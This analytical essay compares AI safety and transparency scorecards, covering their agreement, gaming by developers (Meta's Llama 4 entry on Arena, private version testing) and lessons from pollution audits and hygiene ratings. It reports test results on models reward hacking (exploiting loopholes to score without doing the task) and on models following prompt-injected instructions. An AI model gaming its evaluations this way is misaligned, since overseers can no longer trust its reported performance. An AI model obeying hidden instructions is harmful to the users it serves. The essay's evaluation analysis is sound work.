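| Scorecard | Evidence | What it covers |
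|---|---|---|
| FMTI | Public disclosure | A developer and its flagship model |
| SemiAnalysis count | Published safety-test results | Every model release |
| SaferAI ratings | Written safety frameworks | A developer's framework |
| AI Safety Index | Practice, as a panel judges it | A developer |
| AI Lab Watch | Practice, as one researcher judges it | A developer |
| AI Security Leaderboard | Cost of defeating safeguards | A model |
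| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Refusals and answers | A model |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan) | Behaviour in 17 tests | A model |

These scorecards can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they can measure different things. A developer that publishes the results of every safety test its model fails could score well on transparency and poorly on safety.

### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

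SaferAI first graded developers out of 5, with a grade above 4 meaning strong risk management. *Towards quantitative AI risk management* reports that none came close to that. By July 2025, SaferAI had switched to percentages and 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI had also stopped counting research papers and model cards and scored only developers' frameworks, so its first grades are not comparable with its later ones.

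In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied the 65 criteria to 12 developers. The criteria, adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. One criterion is whether the company defines the greatest risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its tolerance for risk.

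A mark of 0% means the framework does not mention a practice, and 100% means it covers the practice in an exemplary way. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

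A developer that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, according to the paper's summary (its results section gives 51%). So SaferAI gives companies low scores partly because they have not promised things that at least one competitor has.

SaferAI scores the documents as written, so a developer can earn marks for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to stop anything. Stelling and colleagues also point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results.

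SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The scores above predate that update and do not reflect version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in which the company weakened its promise to pause.

### Eight companies on two scorecards

The 2025 FMTI and the July 2026 AI Safety Index have eight companies in common. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly they order those companies. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, we rank the eight companies on each scorecard and square the difference d between each company's two ranks.

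| Company | FMTI score | Rank | Safety Index score | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
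| **Total** | | | | | | **18** |

With n companies, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.79

Two random orderings of eight companies would agree this closely less than 2% of the time, so the agreement is probably not luck. But most of the agreement comes from the top three companies. If we rank only the other five, the correlation falls to 0.2. The two scorecards agree that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lead, but they are little help in judging whether Alibaba is safer or more open than xAI.

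The correlation also depends heavily on DeepSeek, and would be 0.93 without it. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, which earns credit on the FMTI, but the AI Safety Index panel gave the company an F in four of six domains. Releasing weights can count against a developer on the AI Safety Index, because one indicator is whether the developer prevents users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the model.

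The time between FLI's July grades and the December 2025 FMTI has little effect on how closely the two agree. FLI published another edition in December, which covered all of these companies except Mistral. For the remaining seven, the correlation with the FMTI is 0.71 using FLI's December grades and 0.75 using its July grades. xAI fell from fourth of the seven to sixth between FLI's two editions, but only 0.19 points separated fourth place from seventh in December.

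The ordinary correlation between the eight companies' scores is 0.84, well above the average of 0.54 that Berg and colleagues found between pairs of ESG raters with the same measure. But with only eight companies, the confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.97, so AI raters may agree no better than ESG raters do.

The comparison also leaves out the FMTI's three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, because FLI has not graded them. FLI chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are. If it graded these three and found their safety practices mediocre, the correlation would be much lower.

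### Why Meta does better with SaferAI

Published comparisons of the scorecards are rare, but Stelling and colleagues briefly compare their SaferAI ratings with two other scorecards. SaferAI put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the AI Safety Index also ranked Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that the other two raters count work such as safety research and model cards, while SaferAI counts only the commitments in each company's framework.

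We can use the published grades to check how much of the disagreement with the AI Safety Index comes from scope, measurement and weight, the three sources that Berg and colleagues identified among ESG raters. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind an overall score of 2.08 and Meta 1.10. Google DeepMind got a C+ for its frameworks and Meta got a D+. A C+ covers scores from 2.3 up to 2.7 and a D+ from 1.3 up to 1.7, so the gap on frameworks was between 0.6 and 1.4. Frameworks count for a sixth of the overall score, so they contributed between 0.10 and 0.23 of Google DeepMind's 0.98 lead.

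The other five domains contributed at least 0.75, or about three-quarters. SaferAI does not score them, so most of the disagreement is about scope.

The rest is more surprising, because the AI Safety Index judges frameworks under SaferAI's own four headings. SaferAI scored the companies as follows.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 22% | 32% | 23% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 27% |
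| Risk treatment | 27% | 38% | 20% |
| Risk governance | 11% | 35% | 15% |
| **Overall** | **20%** | **33%** | **21%** |

Meta scores higher than Google DeepMind on everything in SaferAI's ratings except risk treatment. If risk treatment counted for 35% of the score instead of 25%, and the other three groups shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would move just ahead. FLI's reviewers choose their own weights, so a reviewer who gives safeguards a little more weight than SaferAI does could rank Google DeepMind above Meta while agreeing with all of SaferAI's marks.

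Different weights cannot explain every disagreement, however. FLI's reviewers gave Google DeepMind and OpenAI the same C+, but SaferAI scored OpenAI at least seven percentage points higher under every heading, so no set of weights could make the two companies' scores equal. FLI's reviewers must have judged at least some of the same material differently from SaferAI, unless they were reading a newer version of a framework. One possible reason is that SaferAI marks Google DeepMind down for discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which a reviewer might treat as normal caution.

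By July 2026, FLI's framework grades for Google DeepMind and Meta had moved closer together, to a C and a C-. Both companies had published new versions of their frameworks that April, so the change does not show that FLI's reviewers had come to agree with SaferAI.

### Agreement from shared evidence

Agreement between two raters confirms their findings only if they worked independently. Suppose that real differences in safety account for 40% of the variation in each rater's scores, mistakes that both raters share account for 30%, and mistakes that each makes alone account for the remaining 30%. The correlation between the two sets of scores would be 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, although safety explains less than half of the variation in either set.

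SaferAI and the AI Safety Index share a good deal of evidence about frameworks. For the Index's July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute published sheets listing percentage scores on SaferAI's criteria. The governance sheet, *Risk Governance* (2025), gave Anthropic 48% and Meta 15%. Stelling and colleagues later gave them 49% and 15%.

The panel's framework grades in that edition followed much the same pattern as SaferAI's overall scores. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each got a D+. The match is weak evidence that SaferAI was right, though reviewers who had never seen SaferAI's work might have reached the same grades.

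The sheets also show how much one set of marks can change. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) gave Meta 69% for risk modelling (working out how a model could lead to a disaster), while Stelling and colleagues gave it 41%. Meta's overall mark for identifying risks fell from 33% to 23%, while Google DeepMind's rose from 17% to 22%, which cut Meta's lead from 16 percentage points to 1.

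In July 2026, SaferAI again supplied indicators and evidence, but FLI left all the scoring to its reviewers. This lets reviewers disagree with SaferAI's marks, although they would still miss anything SaferAI's researchers had missed. The AI Safety Index is not fully independent of AI Lab Watch either, because it uses that site's list of safety research.

The FMTI and the AI Safety Index score developers separately, but both give credit for some of the same disclosures. These include a model's standing instructions, whistleblowing policies, rewards for finding flaws, and outside testing before release. A developer that publishes all of these will rise on both scorecards, even if its conduct stays the same.

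Both scorecards also tend to favour companies that cooperate. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports for the FMTI and answered FLI's survey, whereas Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did neither. This may partly explain the correlation of 0.79.

The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The firm also found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with published tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

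This fits FLI's July 2026 grades, in which Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai all received an F for risk assessment. But SemiAnalysis and FLI both rely heavily on what companies publish. If a company tests its models and keeps the results private, both will record the testing as missing, so their agreement is not further evidence that the company didn't test.

The 3.6% figure should also be read with care because SemiAnalysis counted every release equally. A company that publishes thorough tests of one flagship model and nothing about 19 minor variants would score 5%. The report gives no comparable figure for American developers, so it does not show how far the Chinese companies lag behind them.

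### Tests of the models themselves

Testing a model avoids the problem of missing documents, because the rater can observe what the model does. But each test covers only a small part of its behaviour.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that combines five evaluations. It measures how often models refuse harmful requests, and whether they still answer harmless requests on the same subjects. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. Refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones. One evaluation tests whether models still refuse when users try common tricks to get around refusals.

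The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with attacks using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It leaves out privacy, bias and manipulation, where the right answer depends more on context or judgement.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services but runs open models on its own computers without separate safety filters. This is realistic, because someone who downloads a model can leave out the filters. But closed models may get credit for filters that their developers have added, so releasing a model's weights can earn a developer a point for transparency and also put it at a disadvantage in a safety test.

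Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers some risks that Artificial Analysis leaves out. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, such as a web page. Gray Swan sells security services to several of the developers it ranks, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*.

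iAfrica reports the following results, apart from the figure for Kimi, which comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Lower is better in both tests.

| Test | Model | Developer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Reward hacking | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |
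| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% |
| Prompt injection | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
| Prompt injection | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

The reward-hacking results partly support the AI Safety Index. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, and xAI's model did badly. The exception is Google, which FLI's panel ranked third of nine developers in July 2026. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than even the worst open models.

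Two other Google models came first in the prompt-injection test. Google would rank at the top of a scorecard based only on Gemini 4 Argon's prompt-injection result, and at or near the bottom of one based only on Gemini 3.8 Flash's reward-hacking result.

Google's results do not prove Fakti.bg's conclusion that a model's performance can vary greatly with the type of test, because the results come from different models. Gemini 4 Argon may be much less prone to reward hacking than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in the reward hacking test, so Argon came eighth at best if Gray Swan included it. Google's lead on prompt injection therefore does not extend to reward hacking, whichever of its models we choose.

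The company scorecards also depend on which models the raters examine. The FMTI scores each developer on a flagship model, and FLI uses flagship models for its safety benchmarks and its risk assessment domain. A customer who uses a smaller, cheaper model may be using one that neither rater has examined.

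## Can an AI developer raise its score without becoming safer?

An AI developer can probably raise its score a little by signing commitments, answering a rater's questions and publishing policies, none of which makes its models safer. It is hard to show that any developer did so only for the score. The clearest case of gaming comes from Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer, where Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released.

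### What the cheapest steps are worth

Signing a code or statement is the easiest step, since it may need only an executive's approval. Answering a rater's survey takes staff time, and publishing a policy usually takes lawyers' and managers' time as well. A developer that lets outsiders test a model before release also risks a bad result. Holding back a finished model is the most expensive step, because the developer loses sales while its competitors catch up.

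The Future of Life Institute (FLI) averages six domain grades to get a company's overall score in its AI Safety Index. If reviewers gave equal weight to all n indicators in a domain, raising one of them from an F (0) to an A (4.0) would add this much to the overall score:

4 ÷ (6 × n)

The table applies this to the July 2026 edition.

| Step | Indicators | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the Seoul commitments, the EU's code of practice and the Superintelligence Statement | 3 of 10 in information sharing | 0.20 |
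| Answer FLI's survey | 1 of 10 in information sharing | 0.07 |
| Publish a whistleblowing policy | 1 of 4 in governance | 0.17 |
| Let outsiders test a model before release | 1 of 6 in risk assessment | 0.11 |
| Delay or withhold a model | None | 0 |

Publishing a whistleblowing policy could add more to a company's score than letting outsiders test a model, only because the governance domain has fewer indicators. None of the 37 indicators specifically covers delaying or withholding a model, although a reviewer could give credit for doing so when grading the company's safety framework.

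Alibaba had taken none of the first three steps. Taking all three would raise its score from 0.87 (D-) to 1.30 (D+), almost level with Meta's 1.32, and would not require Alibaba to change a model or run a test.

Some signatures are bigger commitments than they seem. The EU's code requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and to keep the records for at least five years. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Superintelligence Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company that signed it while competing to build more capable AI would be endorsing limits on its own work. FLI counted 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories, but none of those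 companies' leaders.

### How reviewers can discount a signature

FLI's reviewers decide how much each indicator counts, and they seem to give signatures little weight. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments and answered the survey, and its chief executive had signed the Superintelligence Statement. Alibaba had done none of these, but both companies got a D for information sharing.

If each of Z.ai's three steps earned an A, equal weights could not produce that result, because Z.ai would be 3 × 4 ÷ 10 = 1.2 points ahead in that domain. FLI gave its reviewers the same evidence for both companies on five of the other seven indicators. Even if Alibaba had earned an A and Z.ai an F on each of the remaining two, Alibaba would have made up only 0.8 points. Z.ai would still have led by 0.4 points, which is more than the 0.3-point range of a D.

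Mistral had signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code, yet it got a D- for information sharing, below Alibaba. In the safety frameworks domain, one reviewer dismissed such signatures as "generic", and Mistral got an F. It had not published the framework that the Seoul commitments require.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) leaves less room for this kind of judgement, because a developer that meets an indicator gets the point. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in. That is reasonable in a disclosure index, since the effort produces more disclosure, but it could mislead a reader who takes the score as a measure of safety. A developer could also easily improve its rating from SaferAI, which rates safety frameworks, and could overtake every competitor by copying the best practices from their written frameworks.

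### Statements that raters cannot check

Reviewers know what a signature is and can give it little weight, but a false statement is harder to deal with. FLI calls its inability to verify companies' claims a significant limitation, given the high stakes. For example, its evidence on safety frameworks describes Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, according to the company's own survey answer. The reviewers would have little way of knowing if that answer were untrue.

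FLI does not grade some claims that it could not check. For example, it leaves out how much companies spend on protecting their models' weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. This removes one way to game the score, but a company also gets no credit for spending more.

For the 2026 survey, FLI added questions about companies' financial and other ties to the outsiders who test their models. Its reviewers noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their testers, which limits the testers' independence. OpenAI also said that outside testing had finished only after the company's staff had used the model widely. A developer can therefore get credit for outside testing even if its staff use the model before that testing is finished.

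Outsiders can check some disclosures. The programmer Simon Willison found that Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions for its models, left out the descriptions of the tools a model can use. Raters can also test models instead of relying on documents, but this works only if the developer submits the same model it releases.

### The Llama 4 model that Meta entered on Arena

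Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows users two answers to the same question from unnamed models and asks which they prefer. It estimates each model's strength, π, by assuming that model i beats model j with probability

πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Arena then converts the strengths into points, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52%. Arena measures which answers people like, not safety, but it shows what developers do when a ranking brings publicity. FLI also uses Arena's rankings to help decide which companies to grade.

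Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that an experimental version of one of its models, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had optimised that version for conversation, and it was not the version available to the public. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the standard version ranked 32nd on 12 April.

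The 30-place gap may exaggerate the difference, because neighbouring models often had close scores. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 that the research group tracked when Meta released it. That ranking uses different tests, so it is only a rough check, but it suggests that Maverick was neither the second-best model nor as weak as 32nd place implies.

Meta's entry had the word "Experimental" in its name. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta responded to criticism by saying that it experiments with many versions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences.

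Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but his account fits what happened on Arena. Meta gained a rank that its released model did not earn, so this is a demonstrated case of gaming, whether or not Meta broke a rule.

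### Testing 27 versions in private

Meta had also tested many versions on Arena before the release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. In a sample of comparisons collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Developers did not have to release the versions they tested, and Arena did not publish scores for versions that developers withheld.

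A developer that tests many versions and releases the highest-scoring one benefits from luck, because every score contains some random error and the top version was probably luckier than most. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

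Arena replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer that publishes only its best score takes advantage of this noise.

A developer that tests several versions of a model and keeps the best score gains more when the versions' scores vary more. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s, the best of 20 will be about 1.9s above average, and the best of 50 about 2.2s above. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tested 20 versions and estimated a gain of about 50 points, which implies that s is roughly 27. (A summary box in their paper gives a larger gain, 100 points from ten versions, which does not fit the main text.) Arena simulated 50 versions with 3,000 votes and found a gain of 11 points, so s would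 be about 5.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note defending Arena's position, simulates identical versions of a model, whose scores differ only by luck, while Singh and colleagues simulate versions that also differ in quality. The note also argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a leaderboard's job, and that the effect of luck disappears as new users vote.

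Arena's argument works if the highest-scoring version is better for most purposes, but not if it is only better at pleasing people who vote on Arena. Singh and colleagues tested how much those two kinds of improvement could differ by training three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with different shares from Arena. They then measured how often each copy beat a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from Arena users, and how well it did on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

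| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard without improving its general knowledge. Arena objected that this does not show what would happen on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's human rankings, but that correlation might weaken once developers train specifically for one of them.

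The experiment shows that developers had an opportunity, but it doesn't show that any of them used it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena. They also found that 7.3% of users' questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* was written mostly by researchers at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed Cohere's model to users less often than closed competitors' models. Arena says it lets any developer test as many versions as it has room for, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Neither side is neutral, but the number of versions tested privately is not seriously disputed.

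### What Arena changed

In its reply, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The rules that LMArena (2025) published that September are stricter. The score of any model tested before its release is now preliminary until the model has enough new votes, and only models available to the public can appear on the leaderboard. Arena also promises to publish a list of the models it has retired.

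New votes should remove most of the benefit of luck, since luck in earlier votes doesn't carry over to new ones. The rule on public availability should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case if Arena enforces it. Arena had already said its policy was always to publish results only for publicly available models, yet Meta's experimental version had reached second place.

Developers may still test several private versions and release whichever does best. Singh and colleagues had recommended that Arena publish every version's score and limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. Willison objected to Arena's first response on similar grounds, arguing that the leaderboard encourages gaming if a company can submit dozens of models and withhold all but the best score. New votes do not solve this problem if the company has chosen a model that really does please Arena's users more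 but is no better at anything else.

The same could happen with safety tests. Four of the five evaluations in Artificial Analysis' Safety Index are public, so a developer could train a model on similar questions. The model would then refuse requests like those in the tests but might still answer dangerous requests that look different. Nothing in the published results shows that a developer has done this.

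### Safety scores that rise with ability

A model can also get a better safety score simply because it has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their general ability and found that the two were closely correlated for many of the tests. A test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, for example, partly measures how much the model knows.

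If a safety test has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability, ability accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in scores. A developer that did no safety work could therefore report better results with each new model as its models became more capable, without cheating or even knowing why the scores rose. More capable models may also be more dangerous because they can better help someone plan an attack, so the safety score could rise along with the risk.

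Artificial Analysis plots its safety scores and refusal rates against its measure of each model's intelligence, so readers can check whether they rise together. If they do, the safety score adds little information beyond the intelligence measure. Whether a model refuses harmful requests also depends partly on what the developer trained it to do, so a very capable model can score badly on refusals.

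FLI's reviewers raised related concerns in July 2026. They described passing common safety benchmarks as "basic functionality", and several pointed out that companies with strong results had also faced reports of serious harm from their products. One reviewer applied "safety-washing" to advertising, saying that companies promote their products as safer than others when they hardly differ on the largest risks. Ren and co-authors' criticism is instead about what the tests measure.

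### How independent are the raters?

Raters can also favour a company, or reward it for agreeing with them. FLI campaigns for AI regulation, and its index includes indicators for companies' positions on safety laws. Another indicator covers endorsing the Superintelligence Statement, which FLI backs. Several of the index's seven reviewers founded or run organisations that work on AI policy or safety. For example, Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for regulation, and Stuart Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

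FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it leaves all the grading to them. It also accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. The grades show no sign that endorsing the Statement helps a company. With equal weights, an endorsement could add at most 0.07 points, and the three highest-ranked companies did not endorse the Statement. But FLI chooses the indicators and reviewers, so a company that disagrees with its view of AI risk has some reason to doubt that the index is neutral.

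Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry it rates. It sells services to several developers and created 12 safety benchmarks with the chip maker Nvidia, whose models it also ranks. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. An Nvidia model did worst on prompt injection, which is some evidence against favouritism but doesn't rule out a milder bias in other results.

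Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, supported by more than 20 other organisations. Some of them, including AI21 Labs, build models. The first version of the index covers the harms that these partners said concerned them most. It leaves out sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and manipulative design, which may be more awkward for companies that sell chatbots.

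Artificial Analysis reasonably started with the least disputed harms, and it plans to add more. But companies can influence a rating by influencing what it measures, even if no one changes a score. Comparing the next version's list of harms with the current one would show whether the omissions were temporary.

The FMTI's conflict of interest involves Kevin Klyman, one of the four researchers who contributed equally to the 2025 edition, who started a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that all the scores were final before then, that Klyman did no further work on the project, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. They do not say when he and Google began discussing the job, so those talks could have started while the team was still scoring. Google's score fell by six points in that edition, and the FMTI's fixed indicators would have left one researcher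 less room to favour a company than FLI's reviewers have.

SaferAI disclosed its work on G42's framework too. Disclosure lets readers allow for a possible bias, but they can't tell from it how large the bias is. Researchers detected favouritism among ESG raters by checking whether higher ratings predicted companies' later conduct. A similar test of AI raters could detect only a very large bias, because these raters are new and rate few companies.

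## What makes a rating change conduct, and do AI scorecards have it?

A rating is most likely to change conduct when the rater can verify that conduct, someone treats companies with low ratings worse, and a company would lose more from that treatment than from improving. Today's AI scorecards are fairly easy to read, and one of them appears twice a year. But the raters verify little of what developers do internally, and there are few signs that anyone acts on the scorecards.

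The evidence for these conditions comes from pollution audits in India, colour ratings of Indonesian factories and hygiene grades for American restaurants. None of these is strictly a third-party rating, because the Indian auditors reported to a regulator and governments issued the factory ratings and restaurant grades. They show what can make an outside judgement effective, but private raters have less power than a government.

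### Auditors whom the polluter does not pay

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

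The researchers worked with the state's regulator to put a random half of 473 plants under a different system for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

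Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit, often just barely. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit, plants under the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Water pollution fell, but air pollution hardly changed.

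Honest reports led to pollution cuts almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from being reported. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

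Duflo and colleagues tested the new system as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when they introduced the accuracy bonus, which suggests that the bonus helped. The parts probably also depend on each other, because an unchecked auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and a plant that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one.

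Even a small number of random checks can catch someone who lies often. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of being measured again, the chance that none is remeasured is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A rater could check AI developers' survey answers in the same way. If a company answered five of 35 questions falsely, checking seven answers at random would catch at least one false answer about 70% of the time. But the rater would need access to the company's internal records.

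### When improvement pays

The Gujarat result fits a simple calculation. Let q be the amount by which an improvement lowers the probability of a bad rating, L the loss that a bad rating causes, and c the cost of the improvement. A company that cares only about money will improve if

q × L > c

Suppose a bad report costs a plant $100,000 and cleaning up costs $50,000. If the plant can easily get a false report, cleaning up might lower its chance of a bad one by only 20 percentage points. That is worth $20,000 on average, less than the cleanup costs, so the plant keeps polluting. If honest auditing increases the reduction to 80 points, cleaning up is worth $80,000 on average and the plant does it, even though the penalty hasn't changed.

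If a bad report costs only $40,000, however, the plant will not spend $50,000 to avoid it, even if the auditing is perfect (q = 1). Because q and L are multiplied, a rating has no effect if nobody cares about it, even if the evidence is excellent, or if companies can get a good rating without improving, no matter how many people follow it. A low c helps in every case, as it did for the polluters that KLD rated.

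### Five colours for Indonesian factories

In the early 1990s, Indonesia's environmental agency had never imposed a fine and had lost 90% of its court cases, according to García, Afsah and Sterner (2008), in *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs*. In June 1995 it turned to publicity instead. Its Program for Pollution Control Evaluation and Rating (PROPER) gave large water polluters one of five colours:

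- Black for virtually no effort to control pollution
- Red for some effort, but not enough to meet the legal standard
- Blue for meeting the standard
- Green for doing considerably better than the standard
- Gold for international excellence, which no plant achieved in the programme's first years

The agency thought raw data would confuse the public. A pass-or-fail rating would have treated a plant that narrowly missed the standard the same as one that had made no effort.

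The agency told 187 plants their colours privately and gave them six months before publishing any. About two-thirds were red or black. García and colleagues followed 145 of the plants and found that all but one of the black plants had moved up to a better colour by December, when the agency began publishing the ratings. The prospect of publicity was apparently enough to start the improvement.

Improved colour ratings alone are weak evidence that PROPER worked, since a plant rated black can only stay there or move up, and the agency was judging the success of its own programme. *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (García López, Sterner and Afsah, 2004) provides a better test because it compares participants' emissions with those of plants outside the programme. It estimates that PROPER reduced two standard measures of water pollution by about 32%, and that plants with poor records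 responded most. The agency chose participants because they were major polluters, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

PROPER had no penalties of its own, but García López and colleagues point out that collecting the information also signalled that the authorities were becoming more serious. A private rater can't send that signal. Pressure from communities and journalists also mattered. Managers surveyed in 1998 said bad ratings had increased it. Plants in densely populated areas responded more than others.

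Managers also said the programme had made them aware of environmental problems. The agency gave each plant a one-page checklist of its performance, which could alert managers to problems they had not known about. The Future of Life Institute gives each AI developer recommendations for a similar purpose.

PROPER was cheap. García López and colleagues put its cost at about $350 per company per year, and the later study put it at $740. About 80% of the budget went on monitoring, inspections and laboratory tests, so the programme was mostly measurement rather than publicity. Once the worst plants had taken their first steps, however, the pressure to go further seemed to weaken.

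### Grades in restaurant windows

Customers see restaurant grades as they decide where to eat. In January 1998, two months after a television report showed filthy kitchens, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, hygiene scores had made no difference to a restaurant's revenue, but afterward an A brought in 5% more than a B.

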